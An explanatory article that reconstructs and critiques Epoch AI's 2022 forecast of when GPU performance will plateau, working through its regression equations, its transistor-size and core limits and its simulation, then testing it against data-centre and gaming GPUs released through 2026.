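# Epoch's "Predicting GPU Performance": the 2022 forecast of when graphics chips stop improving

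## What the report forecasts and why AI forecasters wanted it

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts how fast a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, can become before its transistors can no longer shrink. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu wrote it, and Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published it on December 1, 2022. They concluded that GPUs of the present design would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. The best of them would then perform between 1e14 and 1e15 floating-point operations per second (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

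A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The forecast is for FP32, arithmetic on numbers that each take up 32 bits. The Nvidia A100, a 2020 GPU that AI companies bought in large numbers, peaks at 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in FP32. The forecast ceiling is about 5 to 50 times that.

Neither author expected computing as a whole to stop improving after the plateau. In the comments on *Predicting GPU performance*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, one of them told a reader, "I don't think progress will literally come to a halt," and said other technology would partly make up for transistors no longer shrinking.

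### From transistors to FLOP/s

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon, called a die, that carries billions of transistors wired into circuits that store, add and multiply numbers. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer has a few powerful cores that work through instructions largely in sequence. A GPU has thousands of much simpler cores that work in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for every pixel. The layout also suits neural networks, because training one is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

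Smaller transistors leave room for more cores. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one. Each smaller transistor also uses less energy. Under Dennard scaling, a chip's power use is proportional to its area, regardless of how many transistors it holds, so a denser chip need not run hotter. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, checked these ideas against 4,031 processors that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since 2000. Transistor density depended largely on the manufacturing generation and varied little among GPUs within it. Density alone did not keep up with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (Sun and colleagues use 18 months), but the largest dies also grew.

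Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used a dataset of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the dataset builds on data from Sun and colleagues and contains mostly general GPUs that AI researchers did not commonly use for training.

Manufacturers label each generation with a process size, such as 7 nm or 5 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The label once matched a length on the transistor but no longer does. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu concede that it "seems to be a made-up term", but they use it because their dataset includes it and because they found that it correlates closely with the transistor's smallest physical dimension. Sun and colleagues were more wary and compared densities only among chips from one manufacturer, TSMC, because manufacturers measure process size differently. One reader on LessWrong urged Hobbhahn and Besiroglu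 to switch to transistors per unit of area, which is public for many past generations.

The peak speed of a GPU follows from three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = cores × clock rate × operations per core per cycle

The clock rate is the number of steps, or cycles, that a core takes each second. In one cycle a core can multiply two numbers and add a third to the result, which counts as two operations. The A100 has 6,912 FP32 cores and a clock rate of 1.41 billion cycles per second (1.41 GHz):

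6,912 × 1.41 billion × 2 ≈ 19.5 trillion FLOP/s

*Recomputing ML GPU performance*, by espadrine, points out that manufacturers publish such totals without an official breakdown, and the formula is other people's convention. The 1.41 GHz is the A100's boost clock, the highest rate it reaches when power and temperature allow. Sun and colleagues used the lower base clock, reasoning that a chip cannot hold its boost clock continuously. The same GPU therefore has two defensible peak performance figures, and anyone who extends the data with a mix of the two will introduce jumps that don't reflect changes in the hardware.

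Process size is not in the formula, but it matters because it governs how many cores fit on the die. The weight a forecaster gives it depends on how much of past progress came from more cores and how much from faster clocks. Sun and colleagues called rising clock rates the most important driver of GPU performance, pointing to a threefold increase from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu regarded clock rates as nearly flat for years and left them out of their final model. Their figures support that choice. They found that core counts doubled every 2.7 years, which compounds to more than a twentyfold increase in twelve years, far more than the threefold gain in clock rate.

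### Peak speed and achieved speed

The formula assumes that every core does useful work in every cycle. Real programs don't achieve this, often because cores sit idle while data arrive from memory. *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training* (2021) tested predicting training time on one GPU by taking the time measured on another and scaling it by the ratio of their peak performance, and found this unreliable. Habitat, the paper's own prediction tool, had an average error of 10.2% on the same task.

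The peak in the worked example doesn't apply to large training runs, which use tensor cores, separate units on the GPU that multiply small matrices, usually at 16 bits or fewer. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) assumed 163 trillion FLOP/s for each A100, a rate that Deepak Narayanan and colleagues had measured when training large language models. That is more than eight times the peak in the worked example, but about 52% of the 312 trillion FLOP/s at which Nvidia rates the A100's tensor cores at 16 bits.

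The 2022 forecast excludes tensor cores, so the fair comparison is with FP32 speed on ordinary cores. The A100's tensor-core speed was already rated in the range of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 2020, two years before Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's forecast. Comparing the forecast with the AI speeds advertised for chips would therefore make it seem to have failed before it was published.

Even the right peak performance figure leaves out much of what AI companies now pay for. Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists for November 2026, rates chips for running trained models by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

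### Why forecasters needed an end date

The computation used to train an AI system is the number of chips times the speed each one achieves times the length of the run. Several forecasts of the early 2020s estimated how much computation a very capable system would take and when somebody could afford it. That date depends on how long chips keep delivering more computation per dollar. In the best known of these forecasts, a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years before levelling off. One of the Epoch authors wrote on LessWrong that they had looked into GPU progress to understand that estimate better.

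In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the top GPUs and 2.07 years for those common in machine-learning research. Over a decade, these rates give gains of roughly 16-fold, 10-fold and 28-fold, a range narrow enough to be useful for forecasting. Over longer periods, the date when improvement stops matters more. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain if it stops after ten years and about a 65,000-fold gain if it continues for forty, and a trend line fitted to past prices can't show which to expect.

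For a while, AI developers kept training computation growing faster than chips improved by spending more. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS estimated that computation for large training runs doubled every 7.0 months, while GPU price-performance doubled every 2.1 years. At those rates, the cost of a run has to double every 9.7 months. Budgets cannot grow that fast for decades, and once they level off, better chips are the main remaining hardware source of cheaper computation. CNAS therefore ran a scenario in which hardware stops improving between 2027 and 2035, using dates from "Predicting GPU Performance".

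An end to chip progress would also affect how long companies train their models. Epoch's *The Longest Training Run* argues that a training run should last no more than 14 to 15 months, because a rival who starts later can use better hardware and algorithms. If hardware stopped improving, the rival would lose one of those advantages, and longer runs would make more sense.

### Earlier estimates of the limit

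Engineers had good reasons to expect problems once transistors shrank to a few nanometres. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list several from the literature: thermal noise that disturbs the signal, random variation in the light and chemicals that print the pattern on the silicon, and quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak through a barrier too thin to hold them. There was less research on how these obstacles would affect the speed of a finished chip. The three estimates most relevant to the forecast are of different quantities.

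The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast of chip manufacturing, had the shrinking of the smallest features slowing down and levelling off around 2028. An earlier IRDS white paper had put the end of traditional scaling sooner, at about 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. It also forecast that the physical channel length, the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, would stop shrinking at around 12 nm. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu let process size, the label for a chip generation, fall much further, to somewhere between roughly 0.7 and 3 nm. The figures need not conflict, since channel length and process size are different quantities. But Hobbhahn and Besiroglu took their limit from physical lengths, such as the size of a silicon atom, and applied it to the label. That step is sound only while the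 two shrink together, which they would not do if channel length stopped at 12 nm and the label kept falling.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite Ann Kelleher, Intel's head of technology development, as projecting that chips would reach 1e15 FLOP/s around 2030, which would put Intel at the very top of their own range. In an essay with the same number and date, Kelleher wrote that by the end of the decade the average person would have 1e15 FLOP/s of computing less than a millisecond away. Any number of chips could supply that capacity over a network, so if this is the passage behind the citation, it doesn't support a ceiling for a single GPU. Intel (2022) also announced a more relevant target of a trillion transistors on one package by 2030. That is about 18 times the 54 billion on an A100, although a package can join several dies.

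The last of the three is about transistor density. In a 2021 essay, a writer who goes by Veedrac argued that it could still rise 20- to 100-fold. The lower figure follows from the IRDS roadmap: Nvidia's 2020 GPUs had around 50 million transistors per square millimetre, and the roadmap implied about a billion by 2028. The higher figure requires manufacturers to stack layers of circuits without losing much space to wiring and power. If computing speed rises in proportion to density, a chip the size of the A100 would reach between about 4e14 and 2e15 FLOP/s, which overlaps the upper part of the Epoch range and extends beyond it. The overlap supports Epoch's forecast somewhat, but less than it would if the two estimates were independent, since both rely on the same literature about how small a transistor can get.

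### What the forecast leaves out

Heat is the omission most likely to make the forecast too optimistic, because a chip that cannot shed its heat has to run slower or leave some of its transistors idle, whatever their size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not model heat explicitly, and say only that some of the size limits they used take it into account. When asked about cooling on LessWrong, one of them said they had looked into it and found no clear consensus. They also considered Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, but dropped it because most estimates based on it gave predictions very similar to those from size. In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that the power of flagship GPUs had risen from around 150 watts to around 300, then slowed as it approached what air or water cooling could remove. The first 7 nm GPUs also used an unusual amount of power for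 their area, though only eight of them existed at the time. Epoch estimated the limit on energy efficiency in a separate 2023 paper.

Three-dimensional chips could make the forecast too low, because stacking circuits adds transistors without shrinking them and the model has no term for this. The model also leaves out other kinds of computer, such as quantum, optical, analog and neuromorphic (built to imitate networks of neurons). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted that any of these would take over when shrinking stops, because decades of investment have gone into the present kind of transistor and some of the alternatives face size limits too. They said their expertise on this point was limited.

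"Predicting GPU Performance" leaves out price because Epoch found it too hard to estimate. Epoch had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar, the quantity that AI forecasters use. A GPU at the performance ceiling could still get cheaper for years as factories pay off their equipment, or more expensive if few companies can make it.

The forecast makes two more assumptions about how GPUs reach the performance ceiling. The first is that software can keep many times more cores busy at once than it does today, which Epoch was not sure is possible. The second is that transistors will keep shrinking as fast as they did over the previous 15 years, although research budgets cannot grow exponentially forever. If the shrinking slows, performance will plateau later but at the same level.

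## Building the forecast step by step

Epoch AI's forecast uses regression, the statistical method of fitting a line through scattered data. One equation relates a GPU's peak performance to its features, and two more project those features along their past trends until they reach a limit. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the combined equations 1,000 times, changing the limits and trends, to see how much the results varied.

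### The data and the candidate features

Sun and colleagues, whose data Epoch built on, took specifications from the TechPowerUp and WikiChip databases and from manufacturers' websites. When a card carried several separate chips, they counted only one, but they treated several chips in one package as a single chip. Anyone adding newer GPUs needs to follow the same rule, because the choice of rule can double a product's recorded performance.

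Epoch AI's study of price-performance also starts in 2006. It leaves out older chips because they predate the advances that let GPUs run general-purpose programs, and because Epoch could not check their performance against data sheets.

From about 150 recorded features, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu picked 21 that might plausibly help to predict FLOP/s. They then applied three filters:

- They dropped features whose correlation with FLOP/s was weaker than 0.5 in either direction, a threshold they call arbitrary. Sixteen remained.
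- They dropped features that did not change steadily over time. The test was whether a straight line through the feature's logarithm explained at least 30% of its variation. Nine remained.
- They dropped features without a causal story of their own. Transistor count went because it follows from process size, and "compute units" went because they are groups of cores. Six remained.

The last filter also removed "shading units", on the grounds that they only serve graphics. This is odd, because Epoch AI's 2023 study of machine-learning hardware treats "shading units / cores" as one quantity. Someone rebuilding the dataset may well find the core count listed as "shading units".

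Three of the six remaining variables directly raise peak performance. These are the number of cores, process size and clock rate. The other three are memory size, memory clock rate and memory bandwidth, which can limit a chip's performance if they are too low.

### From six features to two

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared combinations of these features on two measures. R-squared is the share of the variation in performance that a model accounts for, from 0 to 1. It never falls when a model gains a feature, even a useless one, so they also used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges for each addition:

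BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the fit has to estimate, n is the number of chips, and L is the likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better. A lower BIC is better. With 1,948 chips, a new feature has to raise 2 × ln(L) by more than about 7.6 to lower the BIC.

| Features in the model | R-squared | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 0.936 | −1281 |
| Process size | 0.508 | 2708 |
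| Clock rate | 0.475 | 1343 |
| Cores, process size | 0.950 | −1753 |
| Cores, clock rate | 0.947 | −1218 |
| Cores, clock rate, process size | 0.947 | −1211 |
| All six | 0.968 | −1665 |

The model with cores and process size has the lowest BIC, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose it. But BIC can only rank models that use the same data, and they had clock rates for only about half of the chips. In the table, clock rate alone explains less than process size alone yet has a much lower BIC, which cannot happen when two one-feature models use the same chips. BIC therefore doesn't show that process size is a better feature to pair with cores than clock rate is, or that two features are better than six. The other reasons for the choice are sounder. The pair uses all the data, and the features correlate so strongly that adding more makes each coefficient less certain.

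The high r-squared of 0.936 mostly reflects how manufacturers calculate peak performance. Core count is a factor in the formula for peak FLOP/s, and it varies far more between GPUs than clock rate does, so a model with cores alone was bound to fit well. The good fit is not evidence that core counts will keep growing.

Process size adds only 0.014 to r-squared, and it adds nothing once the model includes clock rate. Adding it then worsens BIC by 7, which is about the penalty for one useless feature in a sample of 1,000 chips. Process size in the two-feature model therefore seems to be largely a proxy for clock rate, since chips with smaller transistors have tended to run faster.

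### The fitted equations

The appendix gives the fitted model as three equations, with process size in nanometres and the year as a decimal (2012.5 is the middle of 2012):

log10(FLOP/s) = 10.0674 + 0.9186 × log10(cores) − 0.3970 × log10(process size)

log10(cores) = −221.6495 + 0.1113 × year

log10(process size) = 128.8780 − 0.0633 × year

The A100 makes a convenient test of the first equation. NVIDIA (2020) lists 6,912 FP32 cores and a 7 nm manufacturing process:

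10.0674 + 0.9186 × 3.840 − 0.3970 × 0.845 ≈ 13.26

Ten to the power of 13.26 is about 18 trillion FLOP/s, some 7% below the actual 19.5 trillion.

In this equation, doubling the cores raises performance by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. At a fixed clock rate, doubling the cores would raise peak performance by 100%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu warn that the coefficients may be inaccurate because the number of cores and process size change together, and they caution against reading a regression like this as cause and effect.

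According to the first equation and the time trends, extra cores add 0.102 to the logarithm of performance each year and smaller transistors add 0.025, so cores account for about four-fifths of the growth. While both trends last, the average GPU's performance doubles every 2.4 years. Once transistors stop shrinking, it still doubles every 2.9 years for as long as manufacturers can add cores. Time explains 88% of the variation in process size but only 41% of the variation in core count, because cheap and expensive GPUs released in the same year have very different numbers of cores.

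Hobbhahn and Besiroglu checked whether curves would fit the trends better than straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Adding a square, logarithm or square-root term improved r-squared by less than 0.01. Some of these curves also gave absurd forecasts in which future GPUs were slower than present ones.

### The size limit

Published estimates of how small a transistor can get are for different parts of it. The lowest that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list, about 0.5 nm, is the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice. They cite *A Single-Atom Transistor* (Fuechsle, Miwa and colleagues, 2012) for this figure. The transistor in that paper was a laboratory demonstration, and Michelle Simmons, one of its makers, says in Physics World's *Researchers make single atom transistor* that its usefulness to conventional industry is "completely unknown".

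"Predicting GPU Performance" sets its own floor at 0.7 nm, citing a prototype FinFET, a transistor whose channel (the path the current takes) stands upright as a thin fin. In *A FinFET with one atomic layer channel*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe a fin about 0.6 nm wide, made from a single layer of molybdenum disulfide instead of silicon. They could place fins no closer than 50 nm apart. That spacing matters more than the width for a forecast of computing speed, because it determines how many transistors fit on a chip.

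Two older estimates are higher. One is 1.3 nm for the thinnest practical insulating layer in a transistor, made up of 0.7 nm for an ideal barrier and 0.6 nm for its rough surfaces. The other is around 3 nm for the shortest gate (the electrode that switches the current) in a silicon transistor.

Later work also suggests that silicon cannot reach the bottom of the range. *Two-Dimensional Semiconductors for State-of-the-Art Complementary Field-Effect Transistors and Integrated Circuits* describes a transistor with a 1 nm gate and a molybdenum disulfide channel, and gives 5 nm as the limit for silicon. According to *Impact of the Schottky Barrier and Contact‐Induced Strain Variations inside the Channel*, a "1 nm" generation would need silicon channels less than 1 nm thick, which conduct poorly. The low estimates therefore depend on factories adopting a new material.

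Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used this evidence to choose a probability distribution for the smallest possible process size. They took a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, with mu = 0 and sigma = 0.5, and shifted it up by 0.5 nm. Its median is 1.5 nm, and 90% of its values lie between about 0.94 and 2.8 nm. They describe 0.7 nm as a hard boundary, although the distribution extends down to 0.5 nm, with a probability of less than 0.1% below 0.7 nm.

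The third equation gives the date at which the average GPU reaches the median limit. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so:

year = (128.8780 − 0.176) / 0.0633 ≈ 2033.2

Rounding in the printed slope makes the calculated date imprecise. The true value behind 0.0633 could be anywhere from 0.06325 to 0.06335, which moves the date between 2031.6 and 2034.8. The error is this large because the model multiplies the slope by the calendar year, a number above 2,000. Anyone refitting the model can avoid it by counting years from the middle of the data, say 2014, instead of from year zero.

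The choice of limit affects the date more than the rounding does. On the average trend, the shrinking stops in about 2029 if the limit is 2.8 nm and in about 2036 if it is 0.94 nm.

### The core limit

When transistors stop shrinking, a chip of a given area can't hold any more of them. Designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The second limit is the point where doing so starts to reduce performance.

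No physical constant sets the minimum number of transistors per core, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu looked at past designs. GPUs in their dataset have between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core. The lowest figure among GPUs used for large machine-learning experiments is 2.4 million in their main text and 2.6 million in their appendix. They expected the limit to lie between the minimum for all GPUs and the minimum for machine-learning GPUs, because they thought designers of machine-learning chips had not tried to make this ratio small. They modeled the limit, in millions of transistors per core, with another log-normal distribution, using mu = 0.3 and sigma = 0.5. Its median is about 1.35 million, and roughly 5% of its values are below 600,000.

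The A100 shows how large a change this implies. It has 54.2 billion transistors, or 7.8 million per core. Some of them form the 432 tensor cores and 40 megabytes of on-chip memory that AI work needs. Reaching 1.35 million per core would require removing much of that circuitry, which would raise theoretical FP32 performance but could make the chip worse for AI. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu mention the opposite risk, that designers may find ways to go below the historical minimum once shrinking ends.

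Rebuilding this step requires two decisions that the published equations leave open. The equation for the features takes the larger of the trend and the limit, which works for process size because it falls to a floor. Core count rises to a cap, so for core count the equation should take the smaller of the two. The cap is the total number of transistors divided by the fewest allowed per core, but the appendix has no equation for the total.

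The missing equation has a large effect on the ceiling. If an A100-sized chip went from 7 nm to 1.5 nm and its transistor density rose with the square of that change, about 22-fold, it would hold 1.2 trillion transistors. That is enough for some 870,000 cores at the median core limit, and the first equation would give the chip about 2.9e15 FLOP/s, nearly three times the top of the published range. At the same two limits, 1e15 FLOP/s needs only about 380 billion transistors. The published simulation must therefore assume considerably fewer transistors per chip than simple geometry would allow.

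### Running the simulation

AI companies buy the fastest chips, so the main forecast is for top GPUs. Ordinary regression would describe average chips, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used quantile regression, which fits a line with a chosen share of the data below it. For process size they used the 5th percentile, since smaller is better. For core count they fitted lines at the 80th, 85th, 90th and 95th percentiles. They had no strong reason to prefer any one of these lines, which rise at different rates, so each run of the simulation uses one chosen at random.

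Each of the 1,000 runs goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the four core trends, and draw a size limit and a core limit from their distributions.
2. Extend the process-size trend until it reaches the size limit, then hold it there.
3. Extend the core trend until the chip reaches the core limit, then hold it there.
4. Put both series into the performance equation.

In every run, growth slows when transistors stop shrinking and ends when the chip can hold no more cores. The median dates for these changes are 2030 and 2033. The first is about three years earlier than the date calculated by hand above because top GPUs move to new manufacturing processes sooner than average ones. The spread across the runs gives the headline ranges for the plateau's date and height.

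Hobbhahn and Besiroglu repeated the exercise for the median GPU. The two limits came later, in 2034 and 2039, and the ceiling was higher, at 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s. But an ordinary GPU can't end up faster than the best one, and both should face the same physical limits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu attribute the higher ceiling to past trends, in which the median GPU's performance doubled every 2.34 years and the top GPU's every 2.69 years. Their best guess is that the best chips have already become harder to improve while ordinary chips are still catching up, so they trust the forecast for top GPUs more and consider the median one an overestimate.

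They are probably right about the median GPU, because its faster growth cannot continue after it has caught up. But the gap also shows a weakness in the main forecast. If physical limits alone set the ceiling, the rate of improvement would affect when chips reached it, but not how high it was. Here, using a different trend raised the ceiling three- to fivefold, so the range of 1e14 to 1e15 depends partly on how fast GPUs improved between 2006 and 2021. One possible cause is the unstated transistor count. If the simulation takes it from the historical trend, in which transistors per chip doubled every 2.68 years, reaching the size limit four years later would by itself raise the count 2.8-fold.

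A third version fitted separate trends to FinFETs, which took over around 2014 and 2015, and to the earlier flat transistors. FinFETs had shrunk faster, so the limits came earlier in this version. The dataset contained few FinFETs, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu treat the earlier limits as mild evidence that their main dates are too late.

### Why chip area is not in the model

Larger dies hold more cores, and the average die roughly doubled in area over a decade. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu still left die area out, mainly because they thought the core count already captured it. By their figures, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years, while the square of process size, which represents transistor area, halved every 3.23 years. The core count grew faster than smaller transistors alone would allow, so larger dies must have made room for the additional cores.

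The second figure appears to be a mistake. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu report that process size halves every 4.76 years, so its square halves in half that time, or 2.38 years. Shrinking at that rate would have made room for all the new cores without any growth in area. The core trend still reflects the area of past chips, so larger dies influence the forecast dates, but they don't influence the ceiling in the same way because Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assume that future GPUs stay about the size of today's.

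"Predicting GPU Performance" also argues that die area would matter little even if the model had missed it. Under Pollack's rule, performance grows with the square root of a processor's size, so a die ten times larger would be only about three times faster. But the rule describes making a single core more complex, while extra area on a GPU mostly goes to more cores. In the paper's own equation, ten times as many cores give 8.3 times the performance. Its remaining argument, that a larger chip costs more and so delivers no more computation per dollar, is irrelevant to a forecast of speed per chip.

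A manufacturing constraint supports the omission better than any of these arguments. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the largest dies had already reached that size. The A100, at 826 square millimetres, was close to this limit in 2020. A single die can get almost no larger, so a manufacturer that wants more silicon in one GPU has to join several dies in a package.

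## Checking the forecast against chips released since 2022

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data end in 2021, so later GPUs are a fair test of each part of their model. The table applies their performance equation to seven of these GPUs. All are for data centres except the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Speeds are for FP32 without tensor cores, in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | Released | Process size (nm) | Cores | Transistors per core (millions) | Predicted speed | Actual speed |
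|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Sept 2022 | 4 | 16,896 | 4.7 | 52 | 67 |
| AMD MI300X | Dec 2023 | 5 | 19,456 | 7.9 | 54 | 163.4 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | Jan 2025 | 4 | 21,760 | 4.2 | 65 | 104.8 |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | 3 | 16,384 | 11.3 | 56 | 157.3 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | Aug 2025 | 4 | 20,480 | 10.2 | 61 | about 80 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 3 | 27,000–32,500 | 10–12 | 89–105 | 130 |
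| AMD MI455X | July 2026 | 2 | 32,768 | 9.8 | 125 | 315 |

AMD lists the speeds of the MI300X and MI355X in a brochure and the speed of the MI455X on its product page. The Rubin speed comes from a June 2026 datasheet that NVIDIA labels preliminary. Epoch AI's table of machine-learning hardware supplies the H100 and Blackwell Ultra speeds.

NVIDIA's datasheet doesn't give a core count for Rubin, so the table shows the range that would produce 130 trillion FLOP/s at a clock rate of 2.0 to 2.4 GHz. Because that range is calculated from the actual speed, the Rubin row isn't an independent test of the equation. The MI455X's count of 32,768 (256 × 4 × 32) is based on a white paper from AMD, which describes 256 "work group processors", each with four units that work on 32 numbers at a time.

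Choosing the process size also takes some judgement. The table uses 4 nm for NVIDIA's "4N" and "4NP" processes, but both are versions of TSMC's 5 nm generation, and entering 5 would lower the predictions for those chips by about 8%. AMD's chips combine dies from two generations, and the table uses the generation of the dies that do the arithmetic. For the MI355X, that is 3 nm. Its other dies are 6 nm, and entering 6 would cut the prediction by 24%.

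### Why the performance equation predicts too little

Every chip in the table is faster than the equation predicts. The equation has no term for clock rate or operations per cycle, so a change in either causes an error in the prediction.

For the MI300X it gives a third of the true speed. Dividing the predicted 54 trillion FLOP/s among 19,456 cores leaves 2.76 billion operations per core per second, which means a clock rate of 1.38 GHz at the usual two operations per cycle. The real chip runs at up to 2.1 GHz, and each core does four operations per cycle:

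(2.1 / 1.38) × (4 / 2) ≈ 3.0

Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) explains how each core in AMD's newest chip can do four operations per cycle. Each unit can issue two instructions at once, and each instruction can multiply and add. A work group processor with 128 cores can therefore do 512 operations per cycle. With 256 of these processors running at 2.4 billion cycles per second, the chip can do about 315 trillion operations per second. A program reaches that speed only if it always has pairs of instructions that can run together.

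NVIDIA's cores still do two operations per cycle, so the error for its chips comes only from clock rate. The H100 runs at up to 1.98 GHz, while the equation implies 1.53 GHz. The RTX 5090 runs at 2.41 GHz, while the equation implies 1.49 GHz.

These errors carry over to the forecast ceiling, which comes from the same equation. With the same number of cores, the ceiling would be 30% higher if a chip beat its prediction by as much as the H100 did, and three times as high if it did so by as much as the MI300X. Forecasting cores, clock rate and operations per cycle separately, then multiplying them, would be a better way to rebuild the model.

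### How much of the forecast range is left

AMD's MI300X passed 1e14 FLOP/s, the bottom of the forecast range for the ceiling, in December 2023, more than three years before the earliest forecast date for a plateau, 2027. Counting only two operations per cycle would halve AMD's figures. The first chip in the table to pass 1e14 would then be the RTX 5090, in January 2025, still two years before 2027.

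The BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, may be an earlier candidate, but its FP32 figure probably doesn't belong in this comparison. Epoch AI's hardware table lists the chip at 2.6e14 in August 2022, before the forecast came out. Its listed speed doubles almost exactly from FP32 to a 19-bit format and again to 16 bits, which is typical of tensor cores.

The new chips rule out a ceiling near the bottom of the range that "Predicting GPU Performance" gave for where growth would end. They don't refute the forecast, because the range extends to 1e15. On a logarithmic scale, the MI455X is halfway up the range, and a chip about three times as fast would reach the top. If the best speed doubles every 2.69 years from here, the rate in Epoch's data for top GPUs, a chip will pass 1e15 in early 2031. That would be two years before the median date for the plateau, and it would show that the whole range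 was too low.

Recent growth has been faster than that, at least on paper. The fastest 2020 chip in Epoch AI's hardware table, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, reached 39 trillion FLOP/s. The MI455X is eight times faster, a doubling every 1.9 years. But one of those three doublings comes from AMD's four operations per cycle. Without it, the doubling time is 2.9 years, slightly longer than in the old trend. Higher power use also contributed. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts the MI455X above 2,000 watts, compared with 1,400 for the MI355X.

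### Why the record stood for two and a half years

No AMD or NVIDIA chip beat the MI300X in non-tensor FP32 until the MI455X in July 2026. AMD's MI325X equalled it in 2024, and the MI350X and MI355X were slower. In early 2026, a forecaster might have concluded from these figures that the plateau had come early.

More likely, AMD was using the chip area for something else. The MI355X has 185 billion transistors, 21% more than the MI300X, but 16% fewer ordinary cores. Its 16-bit speed on matrix cores, AMD's version of tensor cores, nearly doubled, from 1.3e15 to 2.5e15 FLOP/s, while its speed on ordinary cores fell by roughly 4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*. AMD also doubled FP32 speed a year later, which would not have been possible if the chips had reached a physical limit.

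A chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, depends heavily on its design. AMD's MI455X performs 5 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits. AMD expects to release another chip in the same series in 2027, and GamesBeat's *AMD unveils Instinct MI430X GPU for AI supercomputing* reports its 64-bit speed as 288 trillion FLOP/s, nearly sixty times as fast.

### Process size has run ahead of the trend

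The equation for the average GPU gives a process size of about 4 nm in mid-2026 and 2 nm in about 2031. In the model, top GPUs are roughly three years ahead of the average, so they should reach 2 nm in about 2028. AMD's MI455X was already at 2 nm in July 2026.

TSMC, which makes chips for both companies, announced in 2025 that it would start producing its A14 generation in 2028. The name stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, just below the model's median size limit of 1.5 nm. If TSMC keeps to that date, GPUs could pass the median limit around 2029. If the name is taken as a literal size, that would count against the model's estimate of how small transistors can get.

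Process size shouldn't be taken literally, since manufacturers choose the labels. A LessWrong reader made the same objection and wanted transistor density used instead. Epoch AI gave three reasons for keeping process size. The label had correlated with real dimensions in the past. The transistor's smallest dimension isn't clearly a better measure, since a larger one can keep shrinking after the smallest has stopped. The dataset also had too few FinFETs to fit a reliable trend to real dimensions.

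That defence of the label is reasonable as far as past chips go, but the label is a poor basis for extrapolation. In the 2022 IRDS roadmap, gate length shrinks from 16 nm in the 3 nm generation to 14 nm in the 2 nm generation and 12 nm in the 1.5 nm generation, then stays there. The label therefore halves while the gate gets only a quarter shorter.

Transistor density has also grown more slowly than the process label implies. The A100 has 66 million transistors per square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre, which is 1.5 times as dense. If density were inversely proportional to the square of the label, going from 7 nm to 4 nm would have tripled it, and even going to 5 nm would have doubled it.

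Chips at 3 nm have around 180 million transistors per square millimetre. Density would have to rise more than fivefold in two years to reach the IRDS roadmap's figure of one billion by 2028. The industry is therefore well behind the roadmap on density, even though its process names put it ahead of Epoch's trend. Modelling density, as the reader suggested, would be better because a manufacturer can't improve density by renaming a process.

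### Chips are nowhere near the core limit

Core counts have grown about as fast as expected. The MI455X has 4.7 times as many cores as the A100 had in 2020, which is a doubling every 2.8 years, compared with every 2.7 years in Epoch's data.

The number of transistors per core has not moved towards the model's limit, which has a median of 1.35 million. The H100 and RTX 5090 have fewer than the A100's 7.8 million, but the four newest data-centre chips in the table have roughly 10 to 12 million. This doesn't contradict the model, in which designers start reducing transistors per core only once transistors stop shrinking. But it makes the next step look implausible, because between the two median dates, 2030 and 2033, designers would have to cut transistors per core to about a seventh of the MI455X's figure, all for a kind of arithmetic that AI companies use less and less.

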